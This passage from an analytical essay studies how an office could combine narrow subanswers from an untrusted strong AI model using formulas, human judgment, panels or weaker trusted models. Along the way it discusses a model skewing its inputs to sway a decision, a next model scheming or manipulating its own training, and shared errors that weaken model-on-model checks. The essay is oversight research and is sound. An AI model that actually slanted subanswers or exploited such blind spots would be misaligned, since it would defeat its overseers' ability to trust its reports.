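LEAP got more questions right with every model, but its Brier score was slightly worse with DeepSeek and almost identical with Gemini. When Chen and colleagues applied it to evidence that four existing research agents had collected, the average Brier score fell from 0.481 to 0.316. With DeerFlow, one of these agents, both methods got 35 per cent of the questions right.

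Part of the gain comes from the prior, which the direct method did not have. In a smaller test with GPT-5.4 mini on 60 questions, LEAP without its prior had a Brier score of 0.281, worse than the direct method's 0.269. Giving the direct method the same prior improved its score to 0.251, and averaging two such forecasts to match LEAP's computation barely improved it further. Averaging probabilities across the evidence, instead of multiplying likelihoods, scored 0.239. Full LEAP scored 0.206. On these figures, the prior accounts for a little over a quarter of the improvement, and how LEAP reads and combines the evidence accounts for the rest.

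Sixty questions is a small sample, however, and four of the five models in the main test were their developers' smaller or faster models. A stronger model may be better at weighing everything at once. In addition, more than half of the 347 questions were research puzzles with known answers, which Chen and colleagues had rewritten as multiple choice. But the improvement in the smaller test was at least as large on real forecasts, where the Brier score fell from 0.284 to 0.214.

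In the experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, a model lost accuracy when it answered subquestions in isolation. LEAP also has the model read one item at a time, but it shows the full question each time, which may explain the different result. Showing the full question would be a drawback for an office that wants to hide what a subquestion is for.

LEAP does help the office decide what to check, because the program can remove one item of evidence, recalculate and report how far the forecast moves. In the laboratory example, the office could do this for every piece of evidence about staffing and have its expert check the items whose removal moves the estimate past 0.625.

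### AuditForecast

LEAP's results depended heavily on having a good prior. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, concentrated on setting the prior with AuditForecast, a system for yes-or-no questions. The model first looks for a standard quantitative method that fits the question and uses it to calculate a base probability. To forecast whether a share price will end the month above some level, for example, it can use the current price and the usual size of price movements to calculate how often the price would end up that high. The model then lists relevant developments that the calculation leaves out, drops any that overlap, and gives each remaining one a likelihood ratio. A program multiplies the base odds by these ratios.

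Cao and colleagues compared AuditForecast with an ordinary agent that used the same model, searched the web and then wrote down a probability. The test questions resolved in April and May 2026 and came from two prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi. With GPT-5.4, AuditForecast lowered the Brier score from 0.134 to 0.123 on Polymarket questions and from 0.103 to 0.087 on Kalshi questions. AuditForecast's scores were also better than those of the markets' own prices at the time (0.149 and 0.106). With the two weaker models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, AuditForecast still beat the ordinary agent on both markets but did worse than the prices on Kalshi.

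These gains come from the whole system, including a more focused search. To test the combining step separately, Cao and colleagues had the model weigh the same kinds of factors in prose and then choose the final probability itself. On 37 events, the model's probabilities scored 0.082, slightly worse than the formula's 0.076. Adding and subtracting percentage points, which can produce probabilities above 1 or below 0, scored 0.081. With so few events, these differences could easily be due to chance.

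The base probability appears to contribute more than the adjustments. On 369 questions about whether a price or other value would pass a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.098, and the adjustments improved this only to 0.094. This suggests that the office start from the share of comparable laboratories that succeeded and treat the details of its own project as corrections.

Because the system records each adjustment, Cao and colleagues could examine the adjustments after the events. A language model that knew what had happened judged 73 per cent of them to be in the right direction and 66 per cent to be about the right size. Most of those that were the wrong size were too large. The system also left out information it had already found. Only about half of its forecasts of share prices on 22 April listed the ceasefire with Iran as a factor, although news of it drove much of the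 market's rise and often appeared in the search summaries. The formula uses only the factors entered into it, so the other forecasts did not account for the ceasefire.

### What a rule leaves to trusted people

In the scheme, the trusted side has to supply the options, the utilities, the weights and the structure of the model, meaning which quantities it contains and how they fit together. Dawes describes an earlier case with a similar division of work. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one, and civil liberties groups objected. Both sides brought in ballistics experts, who ended up arguing about policy while the politicians argued about ballistics. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, separated the questions. The policymakers named three things that mattered: whether a bullet would stop someone from shooting back, and how likely it was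 to cause serious injury or to harm bystanders. The experts rated each bullet on all three without recommending one. The policymakers could not agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman made them equal. The city adopted the bullet that scored best, which had more stopping power than the standard one and was less likely to cause serious injury.

The case was easier than most. All but eight bullets were clearly worse than some other bullet, and any set of weights would have picked one of those eight. Nobody had reason to think the experts were lying about the ratings. But the case shows that people can agree on a rule while disagreeing about the decision, and that experts can contribute what they know without choosing the outcome.

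None of the three AI systems divides the work this way. In DeLLMa, the user states the goal and lists the options, and one model names the factors, forecasts them and ranks the outcomes. Chen and colleagues fixed LEAP's conversion tables in advance, but one model judges all the evidence and often supplies the prior as well. In AuditForecast, the model chooses the quantitative method, the data, the adjustments and their sizes. A model could skew any of these steps to stop the laboratory, and the arithmetic would still be correct. The studies are therefore evidence that a formula can improve the forecasts of a model that answers as accurately as it can. They did not test an arrangement in which people control the structure and an untrusted model supplies only the numbers.

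Keeping control of the structure is demanding because the rule's recommendation depends on which options and conditions are listed. Suppose the office could rent an existing laboratory for 10 million, and the laboratory would be worth 30 million if the law passes and the office finds staff. Renting is then worth 0.56 × 30 − 10 = 6.8 million, which is better than building, but the rule will recommend building if nobody listed renting as an option. Leaving out a condition can also distort the recommendation. If the laboratory also needs a reliable power supply, and the chance of getting one is independent of the other conditions, building has an expected loss whenever that chance is below about 0.89, however accurate the other three estimates are.

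## Combining subanswers by human or weaker-model judgment

A fixed rule needs a number for everything it combines. The rule for the laboratory values success at 100 million, but someone had to judge that figure, which may cover things as different as testing fees, safer products and the office's standing with the legislature. Other decisions have no agreed formula, such as whether the office should build a cheap laboratory for testing chatbots or an expensive one for testing military systems. Too few such laboratories exist to estimate weights from, and how much hiring matters depends on which kind the office builds. Someone therefore has to read the checked subanswers and weigh them by overall judgment, a method called judgmental synthesis.

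Formulas have usually outperformed judgment where researchers could compare the two. The office should therefore calculate what it can and use judgment only for the rest.

### The mediating assessments protocol

Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed a procedure for such decisions in MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). They worry that people form an impression early, often from little evidence, and then read everything else to fit it. In an interview that the NZ Herald carried, Kahneman said that one of the main purposes of the protocol was "basically to delay intuition". Applied to the laboratory, it would work like this:

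1. Before the evidence comes in, the office lists a handful of aspects that matter, such as equipment, law, staffing and public benefit.
2. Different people assess each aspect, using only the evidence about that aspect and without influencing one another. Each of them ends with a rating of how strongly the evidence argues for or against the laboratory, leaving aside how important the aspect is.
3. The board takes the aspects in order. Members decide, first individually and then as a group, whether to accept or change each rating. Nobody comments on the laboratory as a whole, unless a fact emerges that would end the project by itself.
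4. The board looks at all the ratings together, discusses the whole decision and votes.

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony advise against giving the aspects explicit weights. They argue that executives reject weights because weights make the decision mechanical and leave no room for interactions between aspects. They recommend starting with any aspect that could make the project fail, such as whether a new technology works at all. All three conditions for the laboratory are of this kind.

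The protocol suits the scheme because the subanswers already arrive separately. But the trusted side should write the ratings itself, because a rating for or against the laboratory is a small recommendation, and the questions were kept narrow to avoid taking recommendations from the untrusted model.

The evidence for the protocol is indirect and comes mostly from hiring. Dozens of studies have found that structured interviews, which score candidates on separate traits, lead to more accurate decisions than unstructured ones. In 1956 Kahneman, then in the Israeli army, replaced interviewers' overall ratings of recruits with scores on six traits, including punctuality and sociability. The average of the six scores predicted performance better than intuitive ratings made after unstructured interviews. Intuitive ratings made after the scoring were also useful, and combining them with the average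 gave the best predictions.

That last result supports delaying the overall judgment, but also calculating an average, which the protocol doesn't do. When one strength can make up for a weakness, the office could calculate the average rating and ask the board to explain any verdict that differs from it.

No one had measured the protocol's effect on strategic decisions when the article appeared. The article describes an unnamed venture capital firm whose staff said that the protocol saved time and had led to better decisions on several investments. The staff had just adopted the protocol, so they were not neutral judges of it, and the article concedes that the quantitative effects "will take years to assess".

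### Scoring evidence against rival hypotheses

Intelligence analysts use a similar method, called the analysis of competing hypotheses, which researchers have tested directly. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, and marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. They then judge which hypothesis is most likely, paying most attention to the evidence against each one. The method is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

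Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. Those who had learned it did not follow all its steps. Evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and there were signs that it made judgments less consistent and less accurate. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave people evidence from sources of varying reliability and asked for the probabilities of two hypotheses. The probabilities given by people using the method were no more coherent than those given by people using none, and both groups drew weaker conclusions than Bayes' rule implies.

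A likely problem is that marking evidence "consistent" or "inconsistent" does not record its strength. In the earlier example, a poor response to the office's first advertisements halved the odds of finding enough staff. An analyst could reasonably mark that response as consistent with both hypotheses and then ignore it.

These experiments tested probability judgments, and Kahneman's protocol has people assess the strength of the evidence as well as its direction. Even so, the experiments are a warning that scoring items separately does not guarantee a better overall judgment, and a reason to check whether people follow the procedure they are using.

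### Giving too little weight to good advice

The aggregator also has to give the strong model's answers the right weight. People usually give too little weight to other people's answers. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that people discount advice relative to their own opinion. Participants also formed a view of an adviser quickly, and advisers apparently lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one.

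A later study, Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events. The students then saw another student's estimate for each event and could revise their own, with a bonus for accuracy. If i is the first estimate, a the advice and f the final estimate, then

weight of advice = (f − i) / (a − i).

The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it. In the paper's sample question, a student guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, and the adviser says 1830. A student who moved to 1885 would give the advice a weight of 0.27, the average in the experiment. Equal weights would give about 1868, close to the actual year, 1869. Averaging doesn't always work so well, but equal weights are a sensible benchmark when the adviser is another student who probably knows about as much. Only two of the 30 students gave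 the advice an average weight of at least 0.5.

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the reasons for the adviser's. In line with this, students who knew more gave advice less weight. Students also gave less weight to advice that was further from their own estimate.

An aggregator with these habits could lose much of the strong model's value. Suppose the office's director privately puts the chance of finding enough staff at 0.58, and the model's estimate, after checking, is 0.7. If the director gives the model's estimate a weight of 0.27, the combined estimate is 0.61, and building loses 0.8 million on average. With equal weights, the combined estimate is 0.64, and building gains 1 million on average. Even an equal weight may be too low for the model, because, as *Context of advice* points out, weighting advice equally already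 discounts it when the adviser is more accurate.

Some discounting is right when the check is weak, since the office has no other protection against a slanted estimate. But discounting out of habit is a poor substitute for judging how strong the check is. Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants discounted both good and poor advice, even though they could tell them apart.

It helps if someone on the trusted side answers a subquestion before seeing the model's answer, because disagreement can reveal errors. If Yaniv's explanation is right, someone else should be the aggregator, because a person who has already answered would have an opinion to defend. The aggregator should also see the evidence for each subanswer, so that they can consider more than the office's own reasons.

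*The Bad Thing About Good Advice* reports that people are typically overconfident before they receive advice, and that advice matching their first opinion can make them more so. A director whose staffing estimate matches the model's should become more confident only if the two estimates rest on different evidence.

### People working with AI predictions

Researchers have run many experiments on whether people decide better with help from AI, although most of the systems they tested are now old. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. When the AI alone did better than people alone,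 the combination also tended to do worse than the AI.

That result matters less here because the office has already ruled out following the strong model on its own. The office needs to know whether people do better with the model's help than without it. In the same analysis they did, by 0.64 standard deviations.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays under four conditions: with the image alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI was a 2019 image classifier that gave a probability for each possible disease. Agarwal and colleagues judged accuracy by comparing every reading with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. An August 2026 version of the paper keeps the main conclusions.

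The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, yet its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though the radiologists moved their probabilities towards the AI's. The predictions made them more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. Their accuracy also improved when they were unsure and fell when they were confident. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did make them more accurate.

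Agarwal and colleagues attribute the missing gain to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same image. In the paper's model, underweighting alone would only make the gain smaller, but treating the predictions as independent can make radiologists less accurate with the AI than without it, because they count the same evidence twice. Given these mistakes, the best arrangement sent most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. If radiologists had combined the information correctly, the best arrangement would have sent many more cases to radiologists with AI help.

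The office cannot leave the whole decision to its model, but it can divide the work in a similar way. If it has checked a delivery record thoroughly, it can enter the figure and forbid the aggregator to adjust it. The aggregator can then concentrate on information the model did not have, such as a plan to move the office to another city, which corresponds to the clinical history.

People who give AI too little weight on average can still be misled by its bad advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of cases correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists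 did better, but their accuracy still fell by almost half, from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. Subanswers therefore need to be checked even when the aggregator is sceptical of AI.

The form of the advice also matters. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 Americans photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. (DGP stands for "data-generating process", here the unknown way the AI arrives at its advice.) Participants then saw an AI's recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimates. Across 60,252 pairs of estimates, people moved only 7 percentage points towards the recommendation on average. They moved most when it contradicted a confident first estimate. They hardly moved when it confirmed a first estimate that was already far enough in the same direction, a point that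 Kovach and colleagues put at about 0.62 for "over" and 0.31 for "under".

About half of the participants learned how accurate the AI was and how it had been trained, and the same patterns appeared in both groups. The task was quick and unfamiliar, so the exact thresholds are unlikely to apply to a board, but the result is still a reason to report subanswers as numbers. A director who already puts the chance of the law passing at 0.65 might learn nothing from "likely to pass", even if the model's estimate was 0.9.

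### Panels and the discursive dilemma

An office may prefer a panel to a single aggregator, since a majority can outvote one person's mistake. But a panel has to choose what to vote on. Suppose three judges read the same checked subanswers, and each decides whether each of the three conditions will hold. They all agree that the office should build only if all three hold.

| | Equipment on time? | Law passes? | Enough staff? | Build? |
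|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three judges accept each condition, so the panel will build the laboratory if it votes on the conditions separately. But every judge thinks some condition will fail, so the panel will reject the laboratory if it votes on it directly. This conflict is called the discursive dilemma, and it arises here even though no judge has reasoned badly. It can also arise with only two conditions. If the office had already settled the staffing question in favour of building, the panel would accept both remaining conditions, but judges B and C would still outvote A on the laboratory.

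Using probabilities doesn't remove the problem. Suppose each judge gives two of the conditions a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.48, and each doubts a different condition. Each judge then puts the chance of success at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.48 = 0.39, just below the 0.4 at which building breaks even. If the panel first averages the judges' estimates for each condition, it gets 0.76 for each. Multiplying these gives a 0.44 chance of success, so the panel would build even though every judge would advise against it.

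List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no clever voting rule can avoid the dilemma entirely. Their result covers any set of questions that includes at least two separate propositions and the claim that both are true. No procedure can meet all of these requirements:

- It works for every combination of individually consistent judgments.
- It treats all the judges alike.
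- It settles each proposition in the same way, looking only at the judges' views on that proposition.
- It always produces a complete and consistent set of group judgments.

A panel that votes on the conditions and deduces the conclusion gives up the third requirement, because it never uses its members' votes on the conclusion. If it votes only on the conclusion, it gives up the fourth, because it decides without an agreed view of the conditions, which an office needs if it wants to record why it built a laboratory.

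Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, asked which of these two procedures is more reliable when the questions have true answers. Voting on the conditions is always better for reaching the right conclusion for the right reasons. It is usually better even when the reasons don't matter.

The laboratory example shows where the exceptions come from. Suppose each judge is right about each condition 70 per cent of the time, with independent errors. A majority of three is then right about a condition with probability

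0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

If all three conditions will hold, the panel that votes on the conditions builds with probability 0.784³ = 0.48. The panel that votes on the laboratory builds with probability 0.27, because each judge favours building only when right about all three conditions, which has probability 0.343. If exactly one condition will fail, the panel that votes on the conditions correctly declines 87 per cent of the time, and the panel that votes on the laboratory does so 94 per cent of the time. Voting on the laboratory makes a panel more likely to decline, which helps when declining is correct.

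With the original probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, the panel that votes on the conditions is right 71 per cent of the time, and the panel that votes on the laboratory is right 65 per cent of the time. The office gains an average of 10.6 million if it follows the first panel, 6.3 million if it follows the second, and 4.8 million if it builds without consulting anyone. But if each condition were as likely to fail as to hold, the panel that votes on the laboratory would be right slightly more often, 88 per cent of the time against 87 per cent for the other panel.

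These figures depend on the judges making independent mistakes. If the judges all read the same misleading answer about staffing, they will probably all get staffing wrong, and adding more judges won't help much. Giving the judges different evidence protects the office more. For example, one could interview recruiters while another studies past vacancies.

### Weaker models as aggregators

A weaker model that the office trusts could also weigh the subanswers. It can read a long file quickly and repeat the work many times. Two recent studies test whether models can do the most basic part of this job, forming a belief and acting on it sensibly when the stakes are given. Both use problems with a correct formula, so success would not prove that a model can weigh considerations that have no formula, though failure would be a good reason not to give it the job.

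Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, used six small open models, the largest with 12 billion parameters. The models read 200 short cases from 20 datasets in areas such as medicine, finance and education, and first estimated the probability of some event, such as a student dropping out. In a new conversation, they saw the same case with the costs of each kind of mistake, then gave a probability and chose whether to act. If acting wrongly costs c₁ and failing to act costs c₂, a model should act when its probability is at least

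p* = c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

Building the laboratory loses 40 million if it fails, and not building it forgoes 60 million if it would have succeeded, so p* is 0.4. A model that estimates the chance of success at 0.448 should therefore recommend building.

When models without special training answered directly, between a quarter and a half of each model's choices contradicted the probability it had just given. Larger models did little better. The probabilities also changed when the costs appeared, although the evidence was the same. The change exceeded what random variation would explain by 0.16 to 0.24, and a much smaller shift would reverse the recommendation on the laboratory.

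Reasoning step by step before answering reduced the contradictions to between 5 and 8 per cent of cases in three of the models, but the others still contradicted themselves in at least 15 per cent. Yamin and colleagues then trained the models to keep their original probability and work through the costs. On kinds of problem seen in training, three of the trained models contradicted themselves less than 2 per cent of the time. The improvement carried over well to new subject areas, but less well to new ways of presenting the costs. When training left out a whole class of presentation, such as bets and trades, three models did worse than they had with step-by-step reasoning and no training.

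The models were also poor at noticing when a problem lacked the costs they needed to decide it. In half of the problems, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence. Answering directly, the untrained models correctly identified which costs were missing, or that none were, in only 11 to 43 per cent of cases. Training raised this to at least 85 per cent, but a single model trained both to spot missing costs and to decide made more wrong decisions. For five of the six models, the best results came from using two trained versions, one to look for missing costs and the other to decide the complete cases. These pairs handled 88 to 99 per cent of cases correctly. The office could copy this by having one model read the file only to check whether anyone has said what a failed laboratory would cost.

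These results measure only consistency, so a model that wrongly believed the law was certain to pass, and acted on that belief, would score perfectly. The models were also much smaller than the ones an office would probably use, and Yamin and colleagues cite other work that found leading models imperfect but fairly coherent.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, covered a wider range of models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They put 16 questions to each model about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked how likely something was, and others asked for a decision. Smolin and Wilder then tested whether one number per case, z, could account for all the answers. They treated z as the model's degree of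 belief and assumed that, for each decision,

log odds of acting = α + β × log odds of z,

where α and β describe how the model responds to that kind of question, and β is positive, so that a stronger belief always makes acting more likely.

This worked well for the most capable models. The belief inferred from a model's answers to one set of questions correctly predicted the order of its other answers for 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A single question was often enough. For the best models, the stated probability alone had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

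Weaker models were less predictable and more affected by how the question was worded. Many needed a stronger belief to act when the decision was described as a bet than when the same stakes were described as losses from two possible errors. The strongest model showed little of this effect. This is a problem for the scheme, since an office may trust a model precisely because it is weak. However, coherence depended on a model's ability, not on whether it was the newest. If the untrusted model is more capable than GPT-5.6 Terra, a model of Terra's level could serve as the aggregator, provided the office has grounds to trust it.

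Where the stakes are known, the office can avoid most of these errors by asking the weaker model only for a probability and having a program compare it with 0.4. But a single answer may be unreliable. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for the probability several times after each attempt. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences in reasoning between attempts. The office should therefore average answers from several fresh attempts, because repeating the question after one attempt would mostly reproduce that attempt's reasoning.

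## Correct subanswers that depend on one another

A program needs the probability that all three conditions will hold before it can compare that probability with 0.4. The earlier calculations multiplied 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 to get it, which is correct only if the conditions are independent. If the conditions affect one another or share a cause, the office can have three accurate subanswers and still not know whether to build.

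### How far three correct probabilities settle the decision

Imagine ten equally likely futures. The equipment is late in two of them, the law fails in two, and the office can't find enough staff in three.

The laboratory does worst if these failures never coincide. They then spoil seven different futures and leave three in which everything works. The chance that at least one condition fails can't be more than the sum of the separate chances of failure, so

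P(all three hold) ≥ 1 − (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3) = 0.3.

The laboratory does best if the failures coincide as much as possible. The futures with late equipment and the futures without the law can all fall among the three without staff, which leaves seven good ones. There can't be more than seven, because all three conditions can't hold more often than the least likely one does:

P(all three hold) ≤ min(0.8, 0.8, 0.7) = 0.7.

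Building is therefore worth between 0.3 × 100 − 40 = −10 million and 0.7 × 100 − 40 = 30 million. The earlier calculation gave 4.8 million, which is within that range, but checking the three subanswers one at a time can't show whether that figure is correct.

Dependence could raise or lower the figure. A law requiring tests would lead companies to compete for the same engineers, so hiring would be hardest when the office most needs to hire. But a government that cares about testing might both pass the law and pay for good salaries.

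The same problem arises when pieces of evidence depend on one another. Suppose the office starts with even odds that the law will pass, and the model finds four reports predicting that it will. Each report is three times as likely to appear if the law is going to pass as if it isn't. If the reports are independent once we know whether the law passes, the odds become 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 to 1, a probability of 0.988. If all four repeat the same interview with a minister, the odds are 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. With the other two conditions unchanged and independent, building is worth 15.3 million at odds of 81 to 1 and 2 million at 3 to 1.

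Sources may also overlap only in part. *Combining Overlapping Information* analyses this case for experts who share some of what they know. Suppose the interview and each reporter's own enquiries contribute equally to a report, with a factor of √3 (about 1.73) each. Counting the interview once and the four sets of enquiries separately gives √3 × (√3)⁴, or about 15.6 to 1. To calculate this, the office has to know what each report is based on as well as how strong it is.

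### The UK AI Security Institute's argument

In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, made this problem central to their argument about automating alignment research. In the plan they examine, AI agents and people study how to make the next model safe. Someone then combines the results into a single probability that the next model is not scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this probability can be badly wrong even if every piece of research is correct up to its stated uncertainty.

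Their example is a set of ten papers that each suggest the next model is not scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of why models behave as they do. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the odds of scheming start out even, and each paper halves them if the theory is right. Ten papers would then bring the probability of scheming down to about 0.1 per cent. But suppose the reviewers, having read the papers, are only 90 per cent sure of the theory, and the papers are worthless without it. The probability is then

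0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.051,

which is about fifty times higher. An eleventh paper based on the same theory would hardly reduce it.

Bowkis and colleagues trace the dependence to three sources. AI agents share weights, training data and the biases of whatever scored them in training. Human reviewers also share biases, and different pieces of research share assumptions and methods. All three could affect the laboratory decision, because one model answers the questions about equipment, law and staff, the same few people check its answers, and every estimate may depend on the assumption that the economy won't slow down.

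Some of these links are easy to notice, such as a technique that two papers share, but others may be unknown. A group of results can be dependent even if every pair within it is independent. The links can also change suddenly. For instance, if the next model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at once.

Bowkis and colleagues assume agents that are not scheming, so even an office with a perfectly honest model would have this problem. Three correct probabilities can support a bad recommendation without any dishonesty, though a dishonest model could exploit the problem.

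Bowkis and colleagues also think that existing oversight methods don't solve this problem. Amplification, debate and similar proposals treat recombining subanswers as simple. In debate, for example, the steps form a deductive argument, so if every step is true, the conclusion is too. Probabilities don't combine in this way. A judge could examine 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 in turn, find no fault with any of them, and still be unable to tell whether the answer is 0.3 or 0.7. The judge lacks information about how the steps are related, which no single step contains. An adequate method would have to model those relations, and Bowkis and colleagues know of none that does so satisfactorily.

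They offer an argument but no measurement of how often such errors would happen or how large they would be. They suggest testing the combining step directly by checking whether models can forecast sets of correlated events. They also expect the problem to grow with the amount of evidence, so an office with three conditions is much better placed than a research team with hundreds of papers.

### Errors that models share

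Researchers have measured one of these sources of dependence, the tendency of different models to make the same mistakes. This tendency matters to the office because asking a second model is one of its easiest checks.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. On HELM, a public leaderboard, they compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they agreed 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for wrong answers picked at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for common developers and designs.

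Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure:

similarity = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the probability that two models give the same answer, and c_exp is the probability that two independent models of the same accuracy would. The result is 0 for models that agree no more than independent ones and 1 for models that always agree. Across 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers. Question difficulty did not seem to explain much of the rise.

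In both papers, models also marked other models' work. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted any mistake it would have made too. It underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong when it didn't know them. We can therefore expect the office's weaker trusted model to let shared errors through and to reject some of the strong model's most valuable answers.

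Judges also favoured models similar to themselves. In Goel and colleagues' example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rated 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's. Llama did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51 per cent to the small Qwen model's 41 per cent. The bias remained for all nine judges after controlling for accuracy, although this correlation doesn't establish that similarity caused it.

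Those models are old, but recent ones share errors as well. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses to a prompt. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A standard formula converts such a correlation, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

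n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For these three models, the formula gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges. A panel of ten, made from five small open models each used with two different prompts, had a correlation of 0.21 and was worth about 3.5 independent judges. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed more generally that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

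The formula also means that n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, however many judges there are. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more models like them could never raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent. Kohli counted an answer as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it. People often disagreed about these sentences, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. However, even on the sentences that people found easy, the nine models were equivalent to only about 2.7 independent judges.

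The office needs to know how much to trust an answer that two models agree on. Suppose the strong model is right on 80 per cent of four-option questions and the checking model on 70 per cent. If their errors are independent, both are right on 56 per cent of questions and both give the same wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.3 × 1/3 = 2 per cent, so an agreed answer is wrong about 3 per cent of the time. Now suppose they are both wrong on 15 per cent of questions, a correlation of about 0.5, and choose the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those cases. Both are then right on 65 per cent and share a wrong answer on 9 per cent, so an agreed answer is wrong about 12 per cent of the time. That is still better than the strong model's 20 per cent error rate alone, but the improvement is much smaller than it would be if the errors were independent.

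One encouraging result for the scheme is that Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of a leading model and those of a small open model. A weak trusted model may therefore be a more independent checker than a second leading model, but it is also less capable. When the researchers added five small judges to six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority's accuracy rose only from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent. The three leading models from different companies did better by themselves, at 93.3 per cent.

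More sophisticated voting methods seem to recover little of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Across four datasets, the stable methods that Kohli tried closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. On the sentence pairs described above, they closed less than 1 per cent. On eight sets of fact-checking questions, neither of the two methods that Hossain and colleagues designed for shared errors beat a simple majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models correctly answered 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

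A low average correlation doesn't prove that agreement is reliable either. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues changed the answer key so that judges with a common bias were wrong together on a fifth of the items. The majority became less reliable, yet the average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which would normally suggest greater independence. Before relying on agreement, the office should test its models on questions with known answers and check which ones fail together.

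### What the office can do about dependence

Sometimes one fact about how the conditions are related is enough to settle the decision. If the office establishes that delivery of the equipment is independent of the law and the staff, only the law and the staff can depend on each other. By the same reasoning as before, the chance that both of those hold is between 0.5 and 0.7. The chance that all three conditions hold is then between 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so building at worst breaks even. The office can investigate whether delivery is independent without the strong model, for instance by asking the supplier whether a testing law would bring a rush of orders.

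**Conditional probabilities.** If the supplier does expect a rush, the office can ask how likely each condition is given the others:

P(all three) = P(law) × P(staff, if the law passes) × P(equipment, if the law passes and the office finds staff).

Suppose the answers are 0.8, 0.65 and 0.75. Their product is 0.39, so building loses 1 million on average, even though the original estimates of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 are all still correct.

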